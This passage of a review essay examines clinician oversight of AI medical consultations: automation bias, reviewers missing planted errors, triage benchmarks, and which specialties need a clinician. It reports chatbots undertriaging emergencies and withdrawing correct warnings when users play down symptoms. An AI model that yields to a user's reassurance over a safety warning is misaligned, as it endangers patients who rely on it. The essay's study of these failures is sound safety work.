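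A reviewer may look less carefully at whatever the AI leaves out. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 39% with the prompts and 71% without them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, and reading images differs from reading a consultation, so the drop may not be the same size when clinicians review consultations.

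The clinician and the AI may also make the same mistake independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the reader and the AI do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. In the Cedars-Sinai data, the AI's advice and the doctor's decision were both poor in about 25 visits, roughly twice the 13 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Perhaps some doctors followed the AI's bad advice, or the same patients were hard for both.

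A Spanish simulation helps to separate these explanations. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, all of them difficult cases. A diagnostic AI ran in every consultation, but each doctor could see its suggestions in only some of them, chosen at random. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. The 17-percentage-point gap may reflect automation bias, but it rests on about 100 consultations and could be chance. The 38.8% is a separate problem for review, because those doctors made the AI's mistake without seeing it, and telling them to check the AI more carefully would not have helped much.

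### Whether clinicians look closely enough

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and counted how many the doctors removed. As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes, 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four:

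- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty draft unedited. Only five noticed the problem in the reply about the child. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

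Biro and colleagues suspect that the good drafts made the doctors less watchful. If so, reviewers in a live service might do worse, because errors there are probably rarer than four in 18. On the other hand, the doctors knew that no patient would receive these messages. No doctors in the experiment wrote replies without a draft, so it cannot show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway.

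*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. Half the doctors, the comparison group, got the recommendations unchanged, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT.

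Doctors given the unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice, so the harm in the other three was probably about twice as large as the gap between the averages. The course did not prevent the harm, but the trial cannot show whether it reduced the harm because every doctor had taken it.

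Clinicians may also accept advice that they partly distrust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. One reason may be that checking takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A doctor can check a flagged spot on an image by looking at it again, but checking a diagnosis in a consultation means working through the patient's history almost from the start.

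Some studies report much less automation bias, partly because they calculate it differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), but the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled them. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2%), but the AI was wrong in only 120 of them. Patients benefit from a low total whatever the reason for it. To judge the reviewer, however, a service needs to know the share of the AI's errors that got through, which Biro and colleagues measured.

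Evidence from live services gives some reassurance that clinicians at least read the AI's drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts, and that nearly all the drafts needed edits before sending. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that drafts often missed clinical context in a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for specialist visits, compared doctors' notes and found no sign that doctors were adopting the chatbot's content wholesale.

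None of these results measures the share of dangerous errors that clinicians caught. A doctor can shorten a message and soften its tone but still leave the wrong dose in it. High agreement with the AI doesn't show that clinicians catch its errors either. In 102,059 virtual primary care visits covered by *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time, but they had access to the list when they chose, so it may have influenced them.

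### When the clinician makes the advice worse

Doctors made poor decisions in about 71 (18%) of the roughly 397 Cedars-Sinai visits in which the AI's advice was optimal or reasonable. They left out urine tests for recurrent infections, prescribed antibiotics for viral illnesses and failed to send patients for in-person care. Doctors had to scroll down to find the AI's suggestions, and Zeltzer and colleagues do not know how many did, so these doctors were not necessarily overriding the AI.

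Clearer evidence that clinicians reject good advice comes from Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that checked the work of clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, in 16 primary care clinics. The software showed a red alert when it classified something in the record as seriously wrong. Experts reviewed the advice attached to 1,000 red alerts and rated it definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' choice unjustified in 716 cases.

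In this trial the AI reviewed the clinician's work, the reverse of having a clinician approve the AI's advice before release. But the clinician has the final say in both arrangements, and so can disregard good advice from the AI. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days between clinicians with and without the AI.

Doctors also gained little from GPT-4 in an American trial that Sánchez reviews. On difficult written cases, they scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test either explanation. In an image-reading study, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who rejected the AI's recommendation were right in only 33 of 104 cases. The g-AMIE reviewers' edits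 also worsened more diagnoses than they improved.

### How many errors reach the patient

Suppose the AI drafts wrong advice in 5% of 10,000 consultations and reviewers catch 40% of the errors. Reviewers then correct 200 of the 500 wrong drafts, and 300 patients, or 3%, still get wrong advice. If reviewers also introduce errors into 1% of the 9,500 correct drafts, another 95 patients get wrong advice, which brings the total to 395, or almost 4%. Review then reduces the number of errors by 105, about half of the 200 that reviewers corrected.

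In general, if *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *h* the share of correct drafts that they spoil, the share of patients who get wrong advice is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*

Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*h*. The last column of the table gives the value of *h* at which the benefit disappears. The second row uses a catch rate of one-third, as in the experiment by Biro and colleagues.

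| AI error rate | Errors caught | Wrong advice if reviewers spoil nothing | Wrong advice if they spoil 1% | Benefit disappears at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 33% | 3.3% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 40% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

In the last row, review increases the share of patients who receive wrong advice, which would have been only 1% without it. A reviewer who introduces an error into one in 100 correct drafts may therefore do harm when the AI is strong, even if the same reviewer would help with a weaker one.

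This calculation treats all errors as equal. If a doctor catches one case of ketoacidosis that the AI missed but orders ten unnecessary throat swabs, the patients are probably better off, even though the total number of errors has risen by nine. A service should therefore estimate the catch rate separately for errors that could seriously injure someone.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers need the skill to notice a missing question or an unlikely diagnosis, and they may lose it if the AI does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which software marks possible polyps on the video. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the endoscopists' centres introduced it. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer,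 in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study covered 1,443 procedures but was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the fall.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between individual doctors. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, so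 the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. The two studies leave it uncertain whether colonoscopists lose skill after using AI.

The colonoscopy results are even weaker evidence about text consultations. An endoscopist who uses the AI still performs the whole examination and looks at the same video. A doctor who only approves drafts no longer interviews patients, and so loses more practice. The skill most at risk may be knowing what to ask next, which a reviewer would need in order to notice the missing question about carbimazole. This concern is plausible, but Sánchez found no direct evidence of skill loss outside colonoscopy.

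### Showing the reviewer the evidence

One proposed remedy is to show the sources or reasoning behind the AI's advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this with 46 doctors working in dermatology (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). The doctors answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and were allowed to change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

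The citations helped because the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question thought that a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But doctors resisted wrong answers less often when a citation seemed to support them. Among doctors who had first answered correctly, 23 of 25 resisted the AI's wrong answer when no citation seemed to support it, compared with 8 of 23 when one did. The numbers are small, and the doctors who saw support may have been less sure to begin with. Still, a service that shows citations should first check that they support the advice.

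The format of the AI's explanation also affects how often clinicians follow its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with explanations in one of three formats. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and about 30% of them followed the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong. Among those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses, 63% to 80% followed a wrong first choice, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong.

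But the step-by-step version also gave the correct diagnosis more often, and its advantage was no longer significant when the researchers compared only cases where all formats were equally right or wrong. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI recommendations. Explanations may therefore improve the average decision without making reviewers much better at rejecting bad advice.

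### Asking for the clinician's own judgement first

A service could hide the AI's conclusion until the doctor has read the transcript and written down a diagnosis. This would show where the two disagree and stop the doctor from simply confirming the AI's draft. However, the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study committed to an answer first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which the AI was wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so committing first may still have reduced the problem.

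The order in which the doctor and the AI give their opinions may also matter less than expected. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. A related technique, cognitive forcing, prompts clinicians to stop and question their first impression. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that it failed to reduce diagnostic errors in a trial with medical students. Forming an independent judgement for every patient would also use up much of the time that the AI was meant to save, so a service might reserve it for cases in which a mistake would be dangerous.

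### Planted errors and workload limits

A service can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding invented cases with known errors to their queue, much as airport security adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. This may also keep reviewers alert, because they see errors more often. The invented messages must never reach a patient. A useful estimate takes many cases. If a doctor catches eight of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. With 40 caught out of 100, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%, so a service would probably have to combine the results of several doctors.

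Limiting reviewers' workload makes sense, but the right limit is uncertain. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure did not follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates seemed to be further off. The doctors who scored the Cedars-Sinai cases spent about 20 minutes on each, or three an hour. In simulations in *For the record*, editing an AI-drafted note took 4.5 minutes on average, or about 13 an hour. Neither pace has been tested as a limit for approving consultations. A service could look for its own limit by gradually raising the number of cases per hour and stopping when reviewers begin to miss more of the planted errors.

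## Cases and specialties that call for a clinician

An AI can reasonably finish a consultation alone when all of the following are true. If any of them is false, that is a reason to involve a clinician.

- There is time to correct a mistake, as there may not be in an emergency.
- The patient can report the deciding facts in writing, without an examination or a test.
- The patient does report them, including facts that seem unimportant.
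- A wrong drug or dose would do little lasting harm.
- The best choice does not depend on the patient's own values.

Different reasons for involving a clinician require different kinds of help. Someone who may be having a stroke needs an ambulance, and a doctor who approves drafts in the morning would be too late. A breast lump needs a physical examination and a scan, so transferring the patient to a doctor on the same text chat helps little. A telephone call or a check of the medical record can supply a missing fact. Approval before release suits a risky prescription, because the doctor can check the dose before the patient takes the drug.

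Specialty is only a rough stand-in for these reasons, though it is easier to sort cases by because a booking form usually shows it. Dermatology covers both athlete's foot and melanoma. The woman on carbimazole had a sore throat, which a list of dangerous specialties would be unlikely to cover. Patients also bring up problems they did not book for, as two did in the Boston study by Brodeur and colleagues.

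### Possible emergencies

People often consult an AI to find out whether they need care. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 KFF poll in which 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

The best-known test of this kind of advice examined ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how researchers wrote 60 scenarios from 21 specialties, ranging from minor complaints to emergencies. Three physicians set the correct urgency for each, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers then ran each scenario in 16 versions, for a total of 960 conversations. The versions varied details such as the patient's race and gender, barriers such as a lack of insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms.

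ChatGPT Health undertriaged 51.6% of the emergencies and overtriaged 64.8% of the cases that needed only home care. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but in one asthma scenario it advised waiting even though its explanation mentioned early signs of respiratory failure. When family or friends in the scenario played down the symptoms, the odds of a different recommendation in borderline cases rose nearly twelvefold (plausible range about 4 to 37), mostly towards less urgent care.

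The researchers also found a fault in how the tool handled suicide risk. It was supposed to direct high-risk users to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American telephone service. But according to Mount Sinai, the alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users said how they intended to hurt themselves.

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it continually updates the model, Pulse Today reported. A retest gives that objection some support. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the original prompt made the AI choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. They also found that the 51.6% undertriage rate rests on only four written cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, each tested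 in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health's answers were not urgent enough in 28 of the 32 asthma versions but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis versions, or 33 of 64 in total. A physician who audited the retest did not think the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

The retest ran the basic version of each case on six general models available in early 2026, though not on ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency cases, the undertriage rate depended heavily on the format:

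| How the case was put and answered | Emergency answers scored as undertriage |
|---|---|
| Original wording, with a choice of four letters | 17% |
| Patient-style wording, with a free written answer | 50% |
| Patient-style wording, with a single letter | 21% |

All the low-scoring written answers were classified as recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. For the ketoacidosis patient with no test results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. That was scored as a miss. In another experiment with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

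The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many emergencies an AI would miss in ordinary use. But advice such as "go if your ketones are high" protects the patient only if she owns a meter, uses it and acts on the result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the free-text answers were similarly conditional on information the model did not have. A hybrid service can have a nurse phone within the hour to ask for the reading, but a general chatbot has to wait for the patient to write again.

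Patients may also lead an AI to withdraw a correct warning. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots with simulated users over more than 5,000 turns of conversation. The chatbots recognised bleeding in pregnancy, reduced movements of the baby and suspected meningitis in children, but lowered the urgency when the user played down the symptoms without adding new facts. In a version for Kenya, the chatbot initially kept the warning in only 2 of 9 such scenarios, but kept it in all 9 after revisions. Developers can evidently reduce the fault, at least in scenarios they have already seen. Until a service has tested this thoroughly, it could require a clinician to agree before the AI withdraws an emergency warning.

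### Examination and tests

A patient's history is often enough for a diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 outpatient study in which doctors who had read the referral letter and taken a history reached the diagnosis that was eventually accepted for 66 of 80 new patients. For the other 14, about one in six, the letter and history were not enough. An AI consultation usually starts with less information, because no doctor has already seen the patient and written a referral letter.

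The retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues gives more recent evidence of how much measurements help. Half of its 60 cases included findings such as vital signs or laboratory values, and the other half described the same illnesses by symptoms and history alone. In free written answers, the models chose an acceptable urgency 84.7% of the time with the measurements and 72.6% without them, and undertriage was about three times as common without them. Part of the gap may be unfair to the models, because the benchmark kept the same "correct" urgency for both versions, and a doctor might also have advised differently without the measurements.

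An examination is worth arranging only if its result could change the plan. The AI can handle a healthy adult's ordinary cold without one because it would add little. But an examination is very important for a pregnant woman with a new headache at 34 weeks, because she may have pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. If she owns a blood pressure cuff, a high reading can speed up the handover to a clinician, but she still needs a urine test and an assessment by a midwife or doctor if the reading is normal.

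### Facts the patient does not mention

Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes a trial in which members of the public used language models to work out what to do about written medical scenarios. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain either to use one of these models or to rely on their usual methods, such as a web search. People who used the models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases.

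Participants using the models chose the right course of action in less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone were right in only 56.3% of cases, so poor communication explains only part of the failure. All three models are now old, and the participants only imagined having the symptoms. The trial is still useful because it compares the same models with and without a human user.

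The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often didn't know what to tell the AI, that small differences in wording produced very different answers, and that users struggled to separate good advice from bad. In two conversations about a brain bleed, the AI correctly told a user who described the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, but told another who called the headache "terrible" to lie down in a dark room. A clinician would probably have asked how suddenly the headache began.

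Hua and colleagues examined the start of the conversation, when the patient's problem is still vague. They use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's first complaint and a description a clinician could use. In one of their four cases, the patient writes that he is throwing up and thinks it may be food poisoning. He later mentions thirst, a "sugar problem" and an insulin injection he skipped because he wasn't eating. By the end, his stomach hurts, his breathing is strange and he plans to go to sleep. He may have diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal.

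Three models, chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, answered his first message with home-care advice and warning signs. None asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. In 9 of 12 runs across all four cases, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. After the researchers added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, this happened in none of the runs.

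However, the models could ask questions earlier and still miss the right one. In further runs, a simulated patient revealed medical facts only when the model asked for them. Before the script made him mention his missed insulin, his diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. Once he mentioned the insulin, all the models recognised the danger, so they had the medical knowledge but had not obtained the fact they needed to apply it.

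The study is very small, with four cases and a single run for each model and condition. It has no human doctors for comparison and no harmless cases to show how often the questions would be unnecessary. It shows that the failure can happen and that a simple instruction may not fix it, but not how common the failure is.

Other tests suggest that AI misses medical history outside these cases too. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which simulates consultations from health records, past medical history was the main information gap for most models, and they often missed allergies as well. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), when a simulated user asked for a focused answer, GPT-6 Sol gave one without obtaining some of the missing history. A better-informed caregiver in the same test volunteered a past parasitic disease and an allergy, and the model used both facts.

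*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that language models overlook missing information because training teaches them to continue the text in front of them and to please the user, neither of which rewards noticing what is missing. This is an argument, not a measured result, and developers can design around the problem. AMIE, for instance, keeps a running list of gaps in the patient's information and uses it to choose questions. A service could also ask everyone about long-term illnesses, regular medicines, allergies, pregnancy, recent surgery and recent travel before the AI gives any advice, and treat an unanswered question as a reason to hand over to a clinician. A short form with these questions would probably have found both the insulin and the carbimazole, though it wouldn't help with a patient who deliberately conceals something.

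### Risky drugs and personal choices

With some drugs, even a simple dosing mistake can cause serious harm. People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can be fatal. Other drugs are dangerous only for certain people. Ibuprofen, for example, is safe for most healthy adults but can badly damage kidneys that are already weak. The AI therefore needs information about both the drug and the patient. When a safe dose depends on a recent blood test, a clinician should check the result before the prescription is issued. For similar reasons, Utah's first pilot of AI prescription renewals excludes drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring, according to Medical Economics (2026).

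Handover to a clinician can also cause harm if the patient runs out of medicine while waiting. The company behind the Utah pilot describes a patient who can't get an appointment for three weeks and has to skip blood pressure tablets. When the drug is familiar and the dose hasn't changed, the delay may be riskier than renewing the prescription without a clinician.

A patient's values matter most when several medical options are reasonable. One man with early prostate cancer may accept a risk of incontinence to have the tumour removed, while another prefers regular monitoring despite the worry. An AI can help with such a choice. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of patients, one participant wrote that the model had carefully explained the pros and cons of three surgical options. Her surgeon may well have had less time to explain them.

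This is the weakest of the five reasons for handover, since the decision belongs to the patient. But a clinician can tell her which operations suit her body and which the local hospital performs well, and can correct a fear based on a mistake. It is sensible for the AI to prepare the patient for the discussion and for the clinician to confirm the choice before anything irreversible happens.

### The specialties compared

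Psychiatric cases can be emergencies, and assessing them depends unusually heavily on what the patient says. No blood test measures suicide risk, and a person in a manic episode may write about a brilliant business plan without mentioning any symptom. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases. They undertriaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time advising care within 24 to 48 hours. Because results varied between cases and chatbots, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 16%. In their explanations, the chatbots often identified a severe decline but cited the absence of active suicidal intent as a reason not to send the person for immediate help. They gave high confidence ratings to all 23 mistakes, so a rule of handing over low-confidence cases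 would not have sent these to a clinician.

Of all the wrong answers in that test, 97% recommended care that was too urgent. The psychiatric emergencies may also have been easier to recognise than real ones, because each message contained every relevant fact and typically ran to more than 500 words. Someone in crisis is unlikely to write in such detail. The result covers only the recommended urgency, so it does not contradict the fault in ChatGPT Health's crisis alerts.

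*Asking the Right Questions* (McCoy, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, gives some evidence that AI performance differs by specialty. The researchers asked six language models to write templates that tell a primary care doctor what to include when asking a specialist for advice, then compared them with specialists' versions. The models covered 97.4% of the specialists' items in nephrology (kidney care), but 68.2% in pain medicine and 61.5% in psychiatry. When the models' templates could be no longer than the specialists' versions, coverage in psychiatry and pain medicine fell below 45%.

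These templates are for one doctor writing to another, so the study does not show how well an AI interviews a patient. It also used models from 2025 or earlier. Still, its results are consistent with the idea that AI has more difficulty in specialties that rely on the patient's story than in those that rely on test results.

In paediatrics, the person typing is usually a parent, who may not know whether the child has a headache or is only irritable. Young children can also deteriorate quickly, and many of their doses depend on weight. At 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, a 10 kg child needs 150 mg. If the parent enters the weight in pounds, as 22, and the AI reads it as kilograms, the dose comes to 330 mg. Checking the weight against the child's age should catch this error, but a clinician or pharmacist should review any drug with a narrower safety margin than paracetamol. In suspected meningitis,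 as in *SIM-UT*'s cases, a parent may also want reassurance when the AI should stand by its advice.

Pregnant patients need tests they cannot do alone, and drugs that are safe for them may harm the baby. A woman may not know she is pregnant, so the AI has to consider the possibility before it suggests medicines. Bleeding or a reduction in the baby's movements needs prompt assessment by a clinician, even if the woman says she feels fine.

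Dermatology depends heavily on looking at the skin. McCoy and colleagues excluded templates that contained only links or instructions for sending photographs, and most of those templates were for dermatology. The language model that Chanda and colleagues tested correctly answered 86.4% of the dermatology questions from which they drew their sample. This is good evidence that the model knows dermatology, but answering questions from cited sources is a different task from deciding whether a mole in a patient's own photograph needs a biopsy. An AI could reasonably advise on mild acne, but a changing mole needs a trained person to examine it, usually with a magnifying instrument.

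The argument for handing cancer cases to a clinician is that diagnosis usually requires a tissue sample, and treatment often involves hard choices between longer life and fewer side effects. Chemotherapy can also weaken the immune system so much that a fever becomes an emergency. A chatbot that doesn't ask about cancer treatment could miss this and treat the fever as an ordinary infection.

Patients with several chronic diseases often take many drugs, and the number of possible interactions rises quickly. Five drugs form 10 pairs, and ten drugs form 45. Software can check known pairs faster than a doctor can, provided the list is correct. It is harder to find out what the patient actually takes, including herbal remedies, and which tablets he stopped months ago, and then to decide which drug to stop when two treatments conflict. The omissions in *AIPatient Arena* are most worrying for this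 group.

With controlled drugs, such as strong opioids and some sedatives, the patient may have a reason to withhold information. Someone dependent on oxycodone may not mention a second prescriber, and someone in severe pain may exaggerate or understate it for fear of losing the drug. A clinician can check prescription records, examine the patient, and offer treatment for dependence. Utah's pilot of psychiatric renewals excludes controlled drugs, so it will produce no evidence on whether an AI could handle them.

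Each area in the table includes cases that need a clinician and cases that an AI could reasonably finish on its own if it has asked about red flags.

| Area | Main reasons for a clinician | Hand over | AI could finish | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatry | Emergency, unmentioned facts | A man who has stopped eating and hears threatening voices | A student who has slept badly for two nights before an exam | Tests on complete written cases |
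| Paediatrics | Emergency, unmentioned facts, dose | A feverish toddler who is hard to wake | A four-year-old with a runny nose who is eating and playing | Mostly simulated users |
| Pregnancy | Emergency, tests, drug harm | Reduced movements at 34 weeks | Mild nausea at eight weeks in a woman who can eat and drink | Mostly simulated users |
| Dermatology | Examination and tests | A mole that has changed shape | Athlete's foot in a healthy adult | Accuracy on questions |
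| Cancer | Emergency, tests, values | Fever during chemotherapy | An explanation of what happens at a routine scan | Argument from medical practice |
| Chronic disease with many drugs | Unmentioned facts, drug harm | A new painkiller for someone with kidney disease who takes a blood thinner | One missed dose of a statin | Omitted history in simulated patients |
| Controlled drugs | Drug harm, unmentioned facts | A request for a higher dose of oxycodone | How to store tablets and return leftovers | Excluded from the psychiatric pilot |

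There is too little evidence to rank specialties by how safely AI handles them. The 60 scenarios used to test ChatGPT Health covered 21 specialties, an average of fewer than three each. Mount Sinai lists children's care, medication safety and languages other than English as future work. The Boston clinic study involved real patients, but Brodeur and colleagues accepted only adults. They excluded known pregnancies because of limits set by the hospital's ethics board, and mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them. A service that wants to include patients from any of these untested groups should therefore test its own system on them first.

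### A routine antidepressant renewal

Suppose a 38-year-old man has taken sertraline at the same dose for three years and asks for another three months' supply. A rule based on specialty would send him to a clinician because sertraline is a psychiatric drug, but the decision is less simple when judged by the five reasons. A healthy adult on an unchanged dose generally needs no examination or blood test, and he has already made the main choice to keep taking the drug. A slow review also has risks, because he could have withdrawal symptoms or a relapse if he ran out and stopped suddenly.

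He may still not mention that he has become suicidal or manic, or that he has started another medicine that interacts with sertraline. He has a reason to answer "no" to every question, because a "yes" could delay his tablets. The AI can reasonably finish this renewal if it has verified his identity, has access to his record, asks about these changes directly and finds nothing new. It should hand him over to a clinician if his answers conflict with the record, or if the record shows a recent suicide attempt or long gaps between refills.

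Utah's pilot with the company Legion Health takes a similar approach. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that patients must be stable and on a psychiatrist's treatment plan, with no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) adds that the AI must hand off any case with signs of suicidality, mania, worsening symptoms, severe side effects or a change in pregnancy status.

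If the patient is in immediate danger, passing the case to a clinician is not enough. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the escalation as immediate, but according to TechRepublic, urgent reviews are supposed to reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours, which could mean days over a weekend. If the man says he plans to kill himself, the AI has to direct him to a crisis line or emergency care at once, whatever happens to the prescription.

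### Calf pain after a long drive

Suppose a healthy 35-year-old woman has had pain in one calf since a seven-hour drive yesterday. She thinks she has pulled a muscle, and plans to massage it and go to work. Her symptoms do not obviously point to a high-risk specialty. Most people with a sore calf have a minor injury, but she may have a deep vein thrombosis, a clot that can travel to the lungs and kill her.

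Hua and colleagues used a similar case of a patient with a swollen calf who took hormonal contraception. Without the extra instruction, all three models began with advice for a strained muscle before asking about the risk of a clot. They were better at finding the missing fact, a long journey, than they had been with the vomiting patient. It came up in every run where the simulated patient answered only what the model asked.

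An accurate history is not enough to settle this case. Doctors often estimate the chance of a clot with the Wells score, which depends partly on tenderness along the deep veins, a difference in calf size, and swelling that keeps a dent after pressure. The patient could measure her calves with a tape, but she might still need a blood test or an ultrasound scan. A doctor who approved the AI's text without arranging an examination would have little more information than the AI had.

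The AI should therefore tell her not to massage the leg, arrange a same-day assessment, and send her history ahead. If she is short of breath, has chest pain or coughs up blood, she needs emergency care immediately. The AI could reasonably finish the consultation if both her calves ached equally after her first run in months, with no swelling or other warning signs. One-sided pain after a long drive doesn't have such an obvious harmless cause, even in an otherwise healthy person.

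## How a system decides to hand a case over

The woman with the sore calf needs an examination the same day, but the software has to distinguish her from the much larger number of people who have only pulled a muscle. It can use written rules, estimate how likely its own advice is to be wrong, or compare several answers. The patient can also ask for a person.

### Written rules, exclusion lists and requests

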